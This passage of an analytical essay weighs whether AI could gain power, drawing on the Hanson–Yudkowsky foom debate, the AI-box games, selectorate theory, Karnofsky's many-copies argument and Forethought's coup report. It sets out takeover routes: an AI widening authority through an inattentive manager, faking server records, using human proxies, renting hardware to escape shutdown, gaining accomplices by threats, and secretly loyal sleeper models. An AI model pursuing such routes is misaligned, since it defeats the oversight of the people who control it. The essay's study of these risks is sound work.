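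Hanson uses present-day firms as evidence. According to the description of the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), firms are already superintelligences of a kind, and they improve only slowly. An aircraft manufacturer can do what no individual could, and it can use its abilities to improve itself, but no manufacturer has outgrown the rest of the world. Firms are made of people, though, so they face limits that an AI project might escape. They can't copy their best engineer or run her at ten times the speed, and each new employee adds coordination work.

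Hanson put the case more compactly in a 2023 essay, which the forum post *What are reasonable AI fears* quotes. He argued that foom requires an advance that is very sudden, that improves abilities broadly, and that one project keeps secret for a long time, and that each of these is rare. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. A reader replied that the first two probably go together, because a system that could improve itself would make fast progress. The chance would then be nearer one in a hundred, which is still low but much too high to ignore.

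### Yudkowsky's answers

Hanson first debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, on the blog they then shared, and again in a live debate in 2011. Their book collects both debates. In one exchange, Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another and which expects to own much of the world economy soon. He thought sensible investors would stay away. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s while trying to build tools that would make people better at building tools. Engelbart's ideas spread everywhere, but his team never gained a large lead over the rest of the world.

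Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was incomplete because a mouse doesn't improve its user's brain, so the same brains had to invent the next tools. An AI system that redesigned itself would improve the system doing the inventing, so past tools are a poor guide to how fast it would progress. He also pointed to evolution, which got from an ape's brain to a human one by blind trial and error, with what look like fairly modest design changes. A deliberate designer might find more such gains.

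Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the importance of architecture, the overall design of an AI system. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, the writer, apparently Hanson, concludes that Yudkowsky expects one project to race ahead mainly because he considers architecture so important. In his nine years as a researcher, Hanson never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Getting a lot of details right mattered more. If that is generally true, no single insight will put one team far ahead.

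A recent commenter on "I Still Don't Get Foom" suggested another route, in which a system asks a better question instead of building better modules. The commenter noted that Semmelweis cut death rates with no new tools once he saw that doctors were carrying disease. Hanson uses Semmelweis as an example of a man nobody listened to. His insight worked at once in the wards he controlled, but more respected men had to spread it, much as Jenner had to spread Jesty's cowpox remedy.

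The two also argued about timing. Hanson extrapolates from long-run economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then almost 70-fold. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. He therefore expects the whole economy to accelerate enormously, not just one part of it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that earlier transitions suggest this one would last roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems with AI systems' goals.

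*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks what rule of inference justifies this, and gives the example of a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. One would predict the damage from what is known about the bomb, since a trend in past explosions would be of little use. The objection seems strong because three growth rates give only two transitions as data. Hanson's second reason for waiting is that people learn to control things by using them. Nobody in 1500 could have done much to prepare for controlling twentieth-century weapons. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* grants that current knowledge of how to control AI is just as inadequate, but denies that the situations match. Learning from experience also requires that early failures leave people able to try again.

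### Law instead of shared values

Hanson disputes the idea that one AI system will suddenly take over by itself, but he does not claim that humans will stay in charge. "I Still Don't Get Foom" says that machines will plausibly become better at nearly all mental tasks. He even allows for a sudden jump with brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, because an emulation that almost works isn't much use. Hanania recounts in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson also expects artificial life to take over the earth eventually, which could well count as an AI takeover.

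In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argues that sharing law with AI systems matters more than ensuring they share human values, which is the goal of many researchers. People who have to move abroad, he says, usually look for a country where they can earn a living, buy what they want and not worry about theft, rather than looking up the inhabitants' answers to a survey about values. When machines become far more capable than people, humans will be more like retirees, with little to sell and a strong interest in keeping their savings. If the machines use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans, they have a reason to leave human property alone, because a precedent for seizing it could threaten their own.

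This argument depends heavily on his case against foom. Law restrains the strong when there are several of them and each needs protection from the others. A single system stronger than everyone else combined would not need that protection. A commenter on *Why not wait on AI risk* expects that even several rival AI systems would find some way to cut humans out of their deals, as European powers often did with their native allies. The colonial example damages Hanson's argument even if AI systems don't combine against humans, because European states kept up a working system of property law among themselves while they took land from people outside it. Retirees are protected because it would be hard to exclude them without making everyone else nervous, and it isn't obvious that humans would be so hard to exclude.

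### After the progress of 2025 and 2026

Hanson's AI timelines now look badly wrong. In 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away and thought the current boom resembled earlier ones. Seven years later, OpenAI's agents already handle many research assignments of a few hours on their own. These agents are not yet human-level AI, but their abilities are hard to reconcile with his forecast.

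Hanson's picture of intelligence as thousands of modules, each needing separate work, has also held up poorly. Developers of language models train one large network to predict text, and with more data and computing power, it tends to improve at translation, law, programming and much else at once. The network may contain thousands of modules, but nobody had to build them one by one. The psychologist Steven Pinker has recently made a claim close to Hanson's, that an intelligent system is good at some problems and not others. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 by any common-sense standard, and that he needs nothing philosophically fancier than this.

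Hanson's view of rival AI systems has held up much better. The transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, made the kind of difference that he doubted any architecture would make. But the Google researchers who devised it published it in 2017, and other companies built their products on it. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a competitor's model, which passes on at least some of what that model has learnt, although Yudkowsky had doubted that AI systems of different designs would be able to share much. Several companies now sell models of broadly similar ability. Building these models took vast amounts of computing power, not just a small team with one clever idea. This fits Hanson's view that progress in software mostly depends on better hardware.

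But the size of these companies weakens his argument in another way. A project that starts with 1% of the relevant resources needs only about seven extra doublings to match everyone else, rather than 17. Selling access to a model is also a limited form of sharing, since customers get the answers but not the weights or the training methods. If a company used its best system mainly to build the next one, its rivals would learn little from it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote, Narayanan says that the view of AI as normal technology holds unless something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously, though he denies that any single lab achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

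Hanson now writes mostly about culture and morality. Of the twelve posts he published between 18 September and 26 October 2026, one, *Beware Othering AIs*, is about AI. In it, he argues that people are treating AI systems as barbarians who will kill humans unless humans enslave them, much as defenders of slavery once said that freed slaves would kill everyone. Because AI systems learn from human culture, he sees them as something like children, who may need discipline while they are young but can eventually be free. He does not discuss foom or dates in the post. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him making a similar comparison earlier, when he likened fears of AI to fears of immigrants and of the next generation.

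The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, agrees there is a tension here but rejects the charge of prejudice against silicon. The people who worry most about AI, including Yudkowsky, are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds. One of Hanson's readers objected that children can't become unimaginably smarter than their parents. Freed slaves and immigrants weren't unimaginably smarter than their neighbours either, so these cases show that people can fear a group for bad reasons, but they don't show how a much more capable group would behave.

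## The case that social skill comes with intelligence

Hanson counts social skills and judgement as separate causes of success, and people who expect a brilliant AI to fail at politics rely on a similar distinction. Yudkowsky rejects this distinction in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. When people hear the word "intelligence", he writes, they often picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, or a professor who couldn't survive outside a university. They say that professional success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain".

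Yudkowsky prefers to compare humans with other animals. Our ancestors had no claws, armour or venom, and their soft fingers couldn't cut stone. An observer five million years ago would have dismissed the idea that they would one day alter DNA. They did it by thinking, which also gave them guns and money. He therefore finds it odd when people object that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI would get money.

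*Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that nerds don't run the world. The book uses "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice, which includes an orator's ability to move a crowd to tears as well as an engineer's ability to reach the moon.

In steps, the argument runs:

1. Charm, persuasion and political sense are abilities of the brain.
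2. A superintelligent AI would be better than any human at everything human brains do.
3. It would therefore be better than any human at charm, persuasion and political sense.
4. Among humans, these abilities win trust, allies and rank.
5. A superintelligent AI would therefore win more trust, allies and rank than any human.

Step 1 is nearly right. An ability doesn't count as intelligence just because it happens in the brain, since brains also produce hunger and stage fright. But judging a group's mood and choosing the right words are mental tasks by any reasonable standard. Some charm comes from a deep voice or a handsome face, though software can generate those too.

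Step 2 is true by definition if "superintelligent" means better at everything. But an AI that surpasses humans at science may not be superintelligent in this sense, and Patel doubts that training on coding would make it so. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about how persuasive an AI would need to be, suggests that it may be harder for AI systems to beat us at persuasion than at mathematics. Persuading other people has long helped humans reproduce, so evolution has probably honed that skill far more. The commenter wasn't sure, because language models already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court. Another reader answered that courtroom argument is highly structured, rewards legal knowledge, and has little in common with whatever Charles Manson used to build a cult. Experiments on persuasion can help settle this, but the evolutionary argument is about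 when AI systems will surpass us rather than whether they can.

Defining intelligence more broadly can't establish the later steps of the argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) usually uses "intelligence" to mean "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimization is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes the agent prefers. That is close to a definition of power. He suggests that for this debate it may be wiser just to point at the "smartish stuff coming out of brains", which can play chess, price bonds and persuade people to buy them. He also points out that our choice of definitions can't change physical reality. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that being able to persuade people leads to holding power over them.

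Yudkowsky's example of money shows why. He says that money exists because people continue to believe in it, but no one person could have created that shared belief by thinking. The most intelligent person alive ten thousand years ago couldn't have bought a goat with a coin she had designed. Humans invented money collectively, whereas the argument is about what a single newcomer could do. An AI system today has an easier task than she did, because it can earn or steal money that everyone already accepts.

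### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives social skill a more limited role. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI system trying to take control:

- *Intelligence amplification*, for making itself more intelligent.
- *Strategising*, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
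- *Social manipulation*, for winning support and talking its way out of human control.
- *Hacking*, for stealing money, computers and infrastructure.
- *Technology research*, for developing weapons, surveillance and space transport.
- *Economic productivity*, for earning money to spend on the rest.

The system wouldn't have to start with all of them. If it were very good at AI research, for example, it could build social skills for itself. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, explains Bostrom's terms for this. A mind's *direct reach* covers what it can already do, and its *indirect reach* also covers what it could do after building whatever it lacks. Two minds with very different talents could have the same indirect reach. A reader of *Superintelligence 8* noted that a system could also start from other advantages. One that excelled only at manipulation could get human researchers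 to improve it, and one with plenty of money could do the same with only ordinary charm.

Bostrom counts one of these abilities as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system with the social superpower would have to be more persuasive than every politician, advertiser and con artist put together, so it would get its way almost by definition. The list therefore describes what would be enough for a takeover, without showing whether any system could reach that level.

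Some conversions would also be much slower than others. A system that rewrites its own code can test the result in seconds, but to learn whether it has become better at forming alliances, it has to form some and see whether they last. Another reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposed that it could practise on simulated people instead, by trying many arguments on a model of the listener and keeping the ones that work. How much it learned would depend on how accurately the model predicted people's reactions, which it could check only against real people.

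### Davis's objection and MIRI's reply

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their great power over the rest of nature. Davis answered that a much larger increase came before humans and had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to compare with us as we compare with mice. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared with a mouse, since elephants don't rule over mice even though their brains are thousands of times heavier.

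Davis also thought Bostrom overstated the importance of speed, since a machine that runs ten times as fast only saves time. He pointed out that a master manipulator has to understand what people consider moral, because an AI that came across as amoral would be at a great disadvantage. If the AI understood morality that well, he couldn't see why getting it to behave morally would be technically hard.

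MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that an AI wouldn't need to be all-powerful. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite many limits, and an AI would need only the same kind of advantage over us. MIRI also expects a far bigger gap than the one between elephants and mice. It quotes Bostrom's estimate that thinking at least a million times faster than a human brain is physically possible. At that speed, a group of AI scientists could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years' worth in a day. As for morality, an AI could understand human morals without adopting them, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. (MIRI complains that Davis overstated Bostrom's claims, but *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* found no significant misrepresentation.)

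MIRI's argument about morality is stronger than Davis's. Con artists understand their victims' sense of decency very well. If Davis is right that manipulation requires moral understanding, the most dangerous systems would also seem the most decent.

The speed argument works better for science than for winning people over. MIRI concedes in a footnote that if a breakthrough needs a particle accelerator, building the accelerator may take longer than the thinking. People can hold up a plan in the same way. If someone takes a minute to answer a question, an AI that thinks a million times faster has almost two years to plan its next sentence, but it still gets only one answer a minute. Suppose that reaching a position of trust takes a human a time $T$, and that a share $w$ of this goes on waiting for other people to act or make up their minds. A newcomer who thinks $k$ times faster needs

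$$T'=T\left(w+\frac{1-w}{k}\right)$$

If $T$ is ten years and $w$ is 60%, the newcomer needs six years even when $k$ is a million. An AI system could shorten that time by dealing with thousands of people at once. But some waits must come one after another, as when a minister wants to see last year's forecast come true before she relies on this year's.

### Intelligence as privilege escalation

In computer security, *privilege escalation* means starting with limited access, such as a guest account, and exploiting weaknesses to gain an administrator's rights. The idea also applies to power in general, because much of the power in a modern society is available only to particular people. A bank pays out to the person with the right password and documents, and an army moves when the right person gives the order. Using such access takes no great intelligence, but intelligence can help someone with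 limited access gain more.

Suppose a company lets an AI system draft orders for supplies, which a manager then signs. The system notices that she signs small orders without reading them, and offers to place those itself. She agrees because it saves her an hour a day. After a year without mistakes, the system places the large orders too, and later chooses the suppliers, who soon learn to do what it prefers. It could have forged her signature in the first week, but it would have kept that access only until an auditor noticed, whereas the slower route gives it authority that people recognise.

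Power also tends to grow in proportion to itself, because money earns money and people in office can appoint their friends. An agent that starts with power $P_0$ and increases it at a steady rate $r$ has, after a time $t$,

$$P(t)=P_0\,e^{rt}$$

Standing largely determines an agent's starting power, $P_0$, while intelligence may raise its growth rate, $r$. An agent that starts with a millionth of an established rival's power needs about 20 doublings to catch up if the rival's power stays constant. That takes 20 years at one doubling a year and 20 months at one a month. On this model, a newcomer with almost no standing can still catch up, but it takes longer.

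The model assumes that people won't add safeguards in response to what the AI does. A reader of *Superintelligence 8* questioned this in the case of an AI that traded shares so well that it was on course to own a large part of the world's wealth. The reader expected people to shut down the stock markets before that happened, or to make buyers sign on paper in person. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a similar view from its writer's friend, who thinks that society, unlike a computer, notices strange events and pushes back. Both replies assume that people would notice in time, but in the purchase-order example the manager saw only good work from the system.

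No one has ever gone from obscurity to control of the whole world, though ambitious people have spent thousands of years looking for ways around the institutions that limit individual power. This is some evidence that those institutions work, but it covers only differences in intelligence between humans. Our rise over the chimpanzees isn't a fair test either, because chimpanzees had no banks, passports or chains of command for us to get past.

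### The AI-box games

In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky tried to show that an AI could talk its way out of confinement. He invented a game in which two people talk over a text link. One plays an AI confined to a computer, and the other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. The gatekeeper wins by refusing until time runs out, usually after two hours. Under Yudkowsky's published rules, the gatekeeper has to keep talking and may not ignore the other player, or demand anything that player can't simulate, such as a cure for cancer. The AI player can't offer real money or favours.

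Yudkowsky played the AI, and the gatekeepers in the first two games both let him out. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article, quotes his account of three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped playing.

Many spectators were astonished. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky quotes one who couldn't imagine anyone being so convincing without offering a tangible incentive. Yudkowsky takes such reactions as a sign that people call things impossible when they just can't see how to do them. The games support that modest lesson.

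The games support little else. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The rules forbid the players to reveal what happened unless both agree, and Yudkowsky's transcripts remain unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument, to curiosity or to a wish to make people take AI risk seriously. The players were all human, and a superintelligence would presumably do better than Yudkowsky, as defenders of the games argue. But a real gatekeeper would have more than a few dollars at stake, and could end the conversation, take a night to think and ask colleagues.

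Even if the AI player won every game, the case for AI power would be incomplete. The gatekeeper already has the authority to open the box, so the AI player only has to persuade one person to misuse it once. That may be enough for an escape, but to govern a country or run a company, an AI would need many people to keep cooperating after they had had time to reconsider.

### Skill belongs to the agent, standing to other people

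*Social skill* is the ability to persuade, bargain and understand people. A good negotiator who moves abroad keeps her skill but loses most of her *social standing*, like the prime minister stranded on an island. A bank there will refuse her a large loan, however persuasive she is, but will lend to a less persuasive man who has repaid his debts for twenty years. Steps 1 to 3 of Yudkowsky's argument concern skill, and step 5 concerns standing. Step 4 connects the two only if skilled people reliably get the chance to earn standing.

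In a follow-up to his post *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky describes meeting chief executives and investors who struck him as impressively competent. He admits that the sample was unusual, since he met many of them at a closed conference whose organisers had thought to invite him. Status also makes people look impressive, so someone who meets a famous investor can't easily tell how much of that impression comes from ability and how much from fame.

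Skill can't supply a track record or accountability on the first day. Patients trust surgeons partly because a surgeon who operates drunk will lose her licence. No court can jail an AI system, although its owner can retrain it or switch it off, which is more control than any hospital has over a surgeon. That control might make people more willing to rely on a weak system, but it becomes less reassuring as the system becomes better able to resist. People also trust those who share their risks. Passengers like to have the pilot on the plane, but an AI system with copies elsewhere would survive a crash.

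Great persuasive skill can even reduce trust. When a listener finds an argument convincing, the odds that its conclusion is true should change like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{convincing})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{convincing})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{false})}$$

A perfect persuader can make true and false claims equally convincing, so its arguments are no evidence that a claim is true and should change nobody's mind. Sensible people who knew they were dealing with such a persuader would stop listening and ask for proof, but many people would lack that knowledge or judgment.

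Defenders of the argument can reply that a socially skilled agent would understand all this, keep its promises and begin with work that others can check. How long it takes to earn trust this way depends on the work. If a system has made no errors in $n$ independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$, so it needs about 3,000 cases without an error to show a rate below one in a thousand. A system that reads 10,000 medical scans a day could finish that many in less than a day, though doctors might need months to find out which readings were right. An adviser on interest rates, with eight decisions a year, would need 375 years. In practice people trust human advisers on much shorter records, and they may do the same for AI systems.

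People don't need to trust the maker of something they can check, such as Hobbes's fortifications. Nobody knew the face, employer or qualifications of Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, but users could inspect the software. Bitcoin launched in 2009, but its total value didn't reach a trillion dollars until 2021, long after Nakamoto had disappeared.

A deceptively aligned system could build as good a record as an honest one, which is bad for its employer but strengthens the case that a skilled system could earn standing.

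The other reply is that an AI system can rely on a person's status instead of its own. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes that it could help one or more human proxies gain power. The same words have different effects coming from a large, frightening man, a child or an AI, and a proxy lets the system choose who says them. The post points out that people have taken over countries before. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI system could also wait for one. It could also back many people at once and drop those who made no progress, so its success would depend less on luck.

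An AI system can borrow an institution's standing immediately. When a law firm uses an AI system to write its letters, the letters go out under the firm's name from the first day, and the firm pays if they are wrong. The firm thus provides the track record, accountability and stake that the system lacks. A system might need to give weeks or months of useful advice to win over someone who already holds high office. Raising an unknown person to that office usually takes much longer. Lenin published his plan for a revolutionary party in 1902 and took power in 1917. Emmanuel Macron won the French presidency only 13 months after founding his movement, but he had already been a minister.

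An AI system that relies on a human proxy's standing can lose its influence, because the standing belongs to the proxy. The senator, for example, could stop taking her AI system's advice. A proxy needs the system less once she has won office, and she can dismiss it unless it has made itself indispensable or has leverage over her. If the system backs several proxies, it depends less on each one, but more people can then compare what it has told them.

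## The case that AI could replace the people a ruler needs

Trust, allies and rank are valuable to a ruler largely because they bring labour. A president needs soldiers to guard her palace, clerks to collect taxes and engineers to run the power grid, and she has to give all of them some reason to work for her. If machines could do the same work, she would have fewer people to win over. An AI system that sought power for itself would benefit too, since it could skip some of the years a newcomer spends earning trust. This argument doesn't depend on either the ruler or the AI being charming.

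### What a ruler pays for support

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, set out *selectorate theory*, a model of how leaders stay in office. The *selectorate* is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smallest group of them whose support she needs to stay in office. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules fix the coalition's size. In a one-party state the selectorate might be the party's members, and the coalition a small group of powerful officials and officers.

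The leader can spend her budget on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private rewards for her supporters, such as monopolies and bribes. Suppose she has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If her coalition has 10 members, she can offer them $100 each in private rewards, which they prefer to the public good. If it has 100 members, she can offer only $10 each, so they prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to them at 50 members. On this theory, leaders with tiny coalitions preside over more corruption because it keeps them in office, even if they are personally no worse than other leaders.

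Supporters also have to think about what a challenger would do after winning. He can promise them anything, but once in office he can pick a new coalition from the whole selectorate. In the model, someone who defects to him has a chance of $W/S$ of a lasting place, where $W$ is the size of the coalition and $S$ the size of the selectorate. A simplified version with private rewards only shows how much this matters. Let $R$ be the yearly budget, and let $\delta$ be the weight that supporters give to next year's income compared with this year's. The challenger can offer his backers the entire budget for one year. To keep her supporters, the leader has to pay each of them, every year,

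$$g=\frac{R}{W}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta W/S}$$

With a budget of $1,000, a coalition of 10 and a $\delta$ of 0.9, she pays each supporter about $18 if the selectorate has 20 members and about $10 if it has 1,000. She keeps nearly $900 in the larger selectorate because her supporters are easier to replace.

If AI systems take over the work of eight of the ten, a leader with a selectorate of 1,000 has to pay the remaining two about $50 each. Her total bill stays at roughly $100 because a challenger could now offer the whole budget to two people. The bill falls to zero only when she needs nobody. So in this model, partial automation makes the remaining people more expensive. If only one technician could restart the robot army, that technician would be in a very strong bargaining position.

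The argument made by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues extends naturally to machines, though they weren't writing about them. Arendt worried about robot soldiers, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that obedient AI systems could also run a dictator's police and civil service, which would leave the dictator with no need for a coalition.

People outside the coalition also have some leverage. States have relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes, so a ruler who treats them too badly gets less of all three. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that a leader who fears revolution may either suppress freedoms or provide more public goods, and that the choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. A government that lived off taxes on a few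 AI companies would lose little revenue if everyone else went on strike. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that once elites have capable AI and humanoid robots, they will have a motive to undo public education and none to support a universal basic income. He presents this as an extreme possibility rather than a forecast. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, finds that the greatest threat to democracies is the large-scale automation of labour and the inequality it may bring, and that automated armies add to the threat.

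Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical evidence for selectorate theory suffers from omitted variable bias, so the effects credited to coalition size may come from something the analysis left out. *Power Tool or Dull Blade* questions how useful the theory's two central concepts are in dictatorships that have no working rules for changing leaders. Both criticisms seem fair and are a good reason to treat the dollar figures above as illustrations. But the substitution argument relies only on the theory's starting point, that a leader falls if enough of the people she depends on desert her.

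### Ordinary ability, multiplied

Replacing people with AI could also help AI systems that have no human leader. In his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it. He supposes that each can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely from a computer can do, without superhuman charm or cunning.

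Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just finished training can run a great many copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that one running copy needs $10^{14}$ a second. The training hardware could then provide

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}}=10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

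of work, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Copies also don't sleep. The average American works about 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours, so 300 million tireless copies would put in the hours of nearly 1.5 billion people. Karnofsky expects them to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, which could soon take their numbers into the billions.

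He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. We would have good reason to worry about those people even if none of them was cleverer than us.

Four years later, the $10^{30}$-operation training run that Karnofsky pictured happening around 2036 looks like it could happen sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years before, or roughly a quadrupling each year. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, so this fleet would need about 18 years at full speed to complete the run. If the fleet kept quadrupling every year, by the end of 2028 it could complete the run within a year, even at well below full speed. That growth would be enormously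 expensive, and it may well stop before then.

The number of copies is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much computing power a human-level worker needs. Karnofsky took his figure from estimates based on the human brain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) uses the amount of text a model produces instead, and estimates that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks at a rate of about 240,000 tokens per eight-hour workday, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million workers. But on software tasks that METR had timed, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for each hour of human work, which gives only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two methods to estimate 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

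The brain method gives about 100,000 workers on the same hardware using Epoch AI's figure for the brain, or about a million using Karnofsky's. (Epoch AI says its own estimate is about 500 times higher than the brain method's, but by its own figures it is about 70 times higher.) These workers can do only what AI could already do in 2025, so even seven million of them couldn't have staffed a hospital.

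Forecasts of the next few years vary just as much. *Counting AGIs* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected the equivalent of perhaps 100 million humans once AI reaches human level. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power.

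Karnofsky's assumption that hardware falls idle when training ends also needs revising. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, by Epoch AI's estimate, and in 2024 it spent most of its research budget on experiments rather than final training runs. All of the company's chips together could therefore run more copies of an AI than the hardware for one training run could. But around a billion people use its products, and they would notice if the chips were used for something else.

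People could switch off the servers, so Karnofsky expects the copies to look for property that is safe from shutdown. He suggests they might recruit human allies to rent buildings and servers in the allies' own names, or fake the records on a company's servers so that its staff saw only ordinary work. He thinks strict limits on how many copies people run wouldn't help much, because a single escaped system could rent idle chips and multiply. Copies that relied on human allies would still need cooperation, but only from a few people, whom they might win over with money, threats or promises. An AI system that needs ten accomplices has a much easier task than a politician who needs ten million voters, though any of the accomplices could still report it to the police.

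### Obedient machines with a human master

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a person could use AI to seize a state. They think the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. They discuss AI that would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. They acknowledge that no such AI exists yet.

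Forethought is most worried about three developments. The first is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person. Human officials can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly, but a leader could replace them with systems trained to obey. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, since lawyers, legislators and the public would want government systems to follow the law, but it could still happen if a government acts in haste. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival rushes to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority.

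A chief executive who has replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems could also tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until systems loyal to him had passed every security test and were flying the army's drones. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until they get a chance to act on them.

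Finally, a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves. Forethought estimates that an AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of its AI by 2030. If only the chief executive could use them, he might have them hack the army's robots or design better weapons than the army has. This danger depends on one project having a large lead, which Hanson doubts will happen, whereas the loyalty problems could arise even with several equal competitors.

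Someone plotting a coup wouldn't need to automate a whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

The report agrees with the critics about where power starts. All its likely culprits already hold office, and a head of state can have robots built to obey him because other people accept that he commands the army. But he would need that acceptance only until the robots were in place, and after the coup he could replace even his closest allies. Hadshar thinks power could become just as concentrated without a coup. Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Hadshar describes her view that once even the largest projects no longer need people, elections, laws and strikes could all continue but stop having much effect.

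*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It argues that AI agents can break the law and act against the regime, that attempts to control their motives are futile, and that automation will also leave many citizens redundant and angry. If it is right about control, dictators have reason to fear their own AI, but so does everyone else. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, points out that someone who seizes a country with AI has to trust it and can't easily use humans to keep it in check. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. Forethought also allows for this, and says that a human leader who takes power in a coup by deceptive systems might hold it only temporarily.

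### How many people can keep a secret

Plots have traditionally needed helpers, and any helper can talk. Suppose a plot needs $n$ people, and each of them independently has a 2% chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that it stays secret is

$$P=0.98^{\,n}$$

If each person independently has a 2% chance of leaking a plot, the chance that it stays secret is about 82% with 10 people, 50% with 34 and 13% with 100. The 2% is invented, but at any fixed rate, bigger plots are much more likely to leak. If AI systems did the work of 97 of the 100, the three remaining people would have a 94% chance of keeping the secret. Forethought applies the same reasoning to weapons, arguing that nobody today could build a private army without many workers noticing, whereas automated laboratories and factories would have no staff to blow the whistle.

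AI systems might report the plot themselves, and Forethought recommends that developers train them to. Copies of one model, given the same facts, tend to make the same choice, so a thousand of them don't provide a thousand separate chances of a leak. If the model reports the plot with probability $q$, and $h$ humans are also involved, then roughly

$$P=0.98^{\,h}(1-q)$$

With three humans, the chance of keeping the secret is 92% if $q$ is 2%, but only 9% if $q$ is 90%. A developer can raise $q$ by training the model well, but a chief executive who controls the training can also lower it. This is one reason Forethought wants armies to buy AI systems from several independent suppliers, so that one dishonest supplier would control only some of them.

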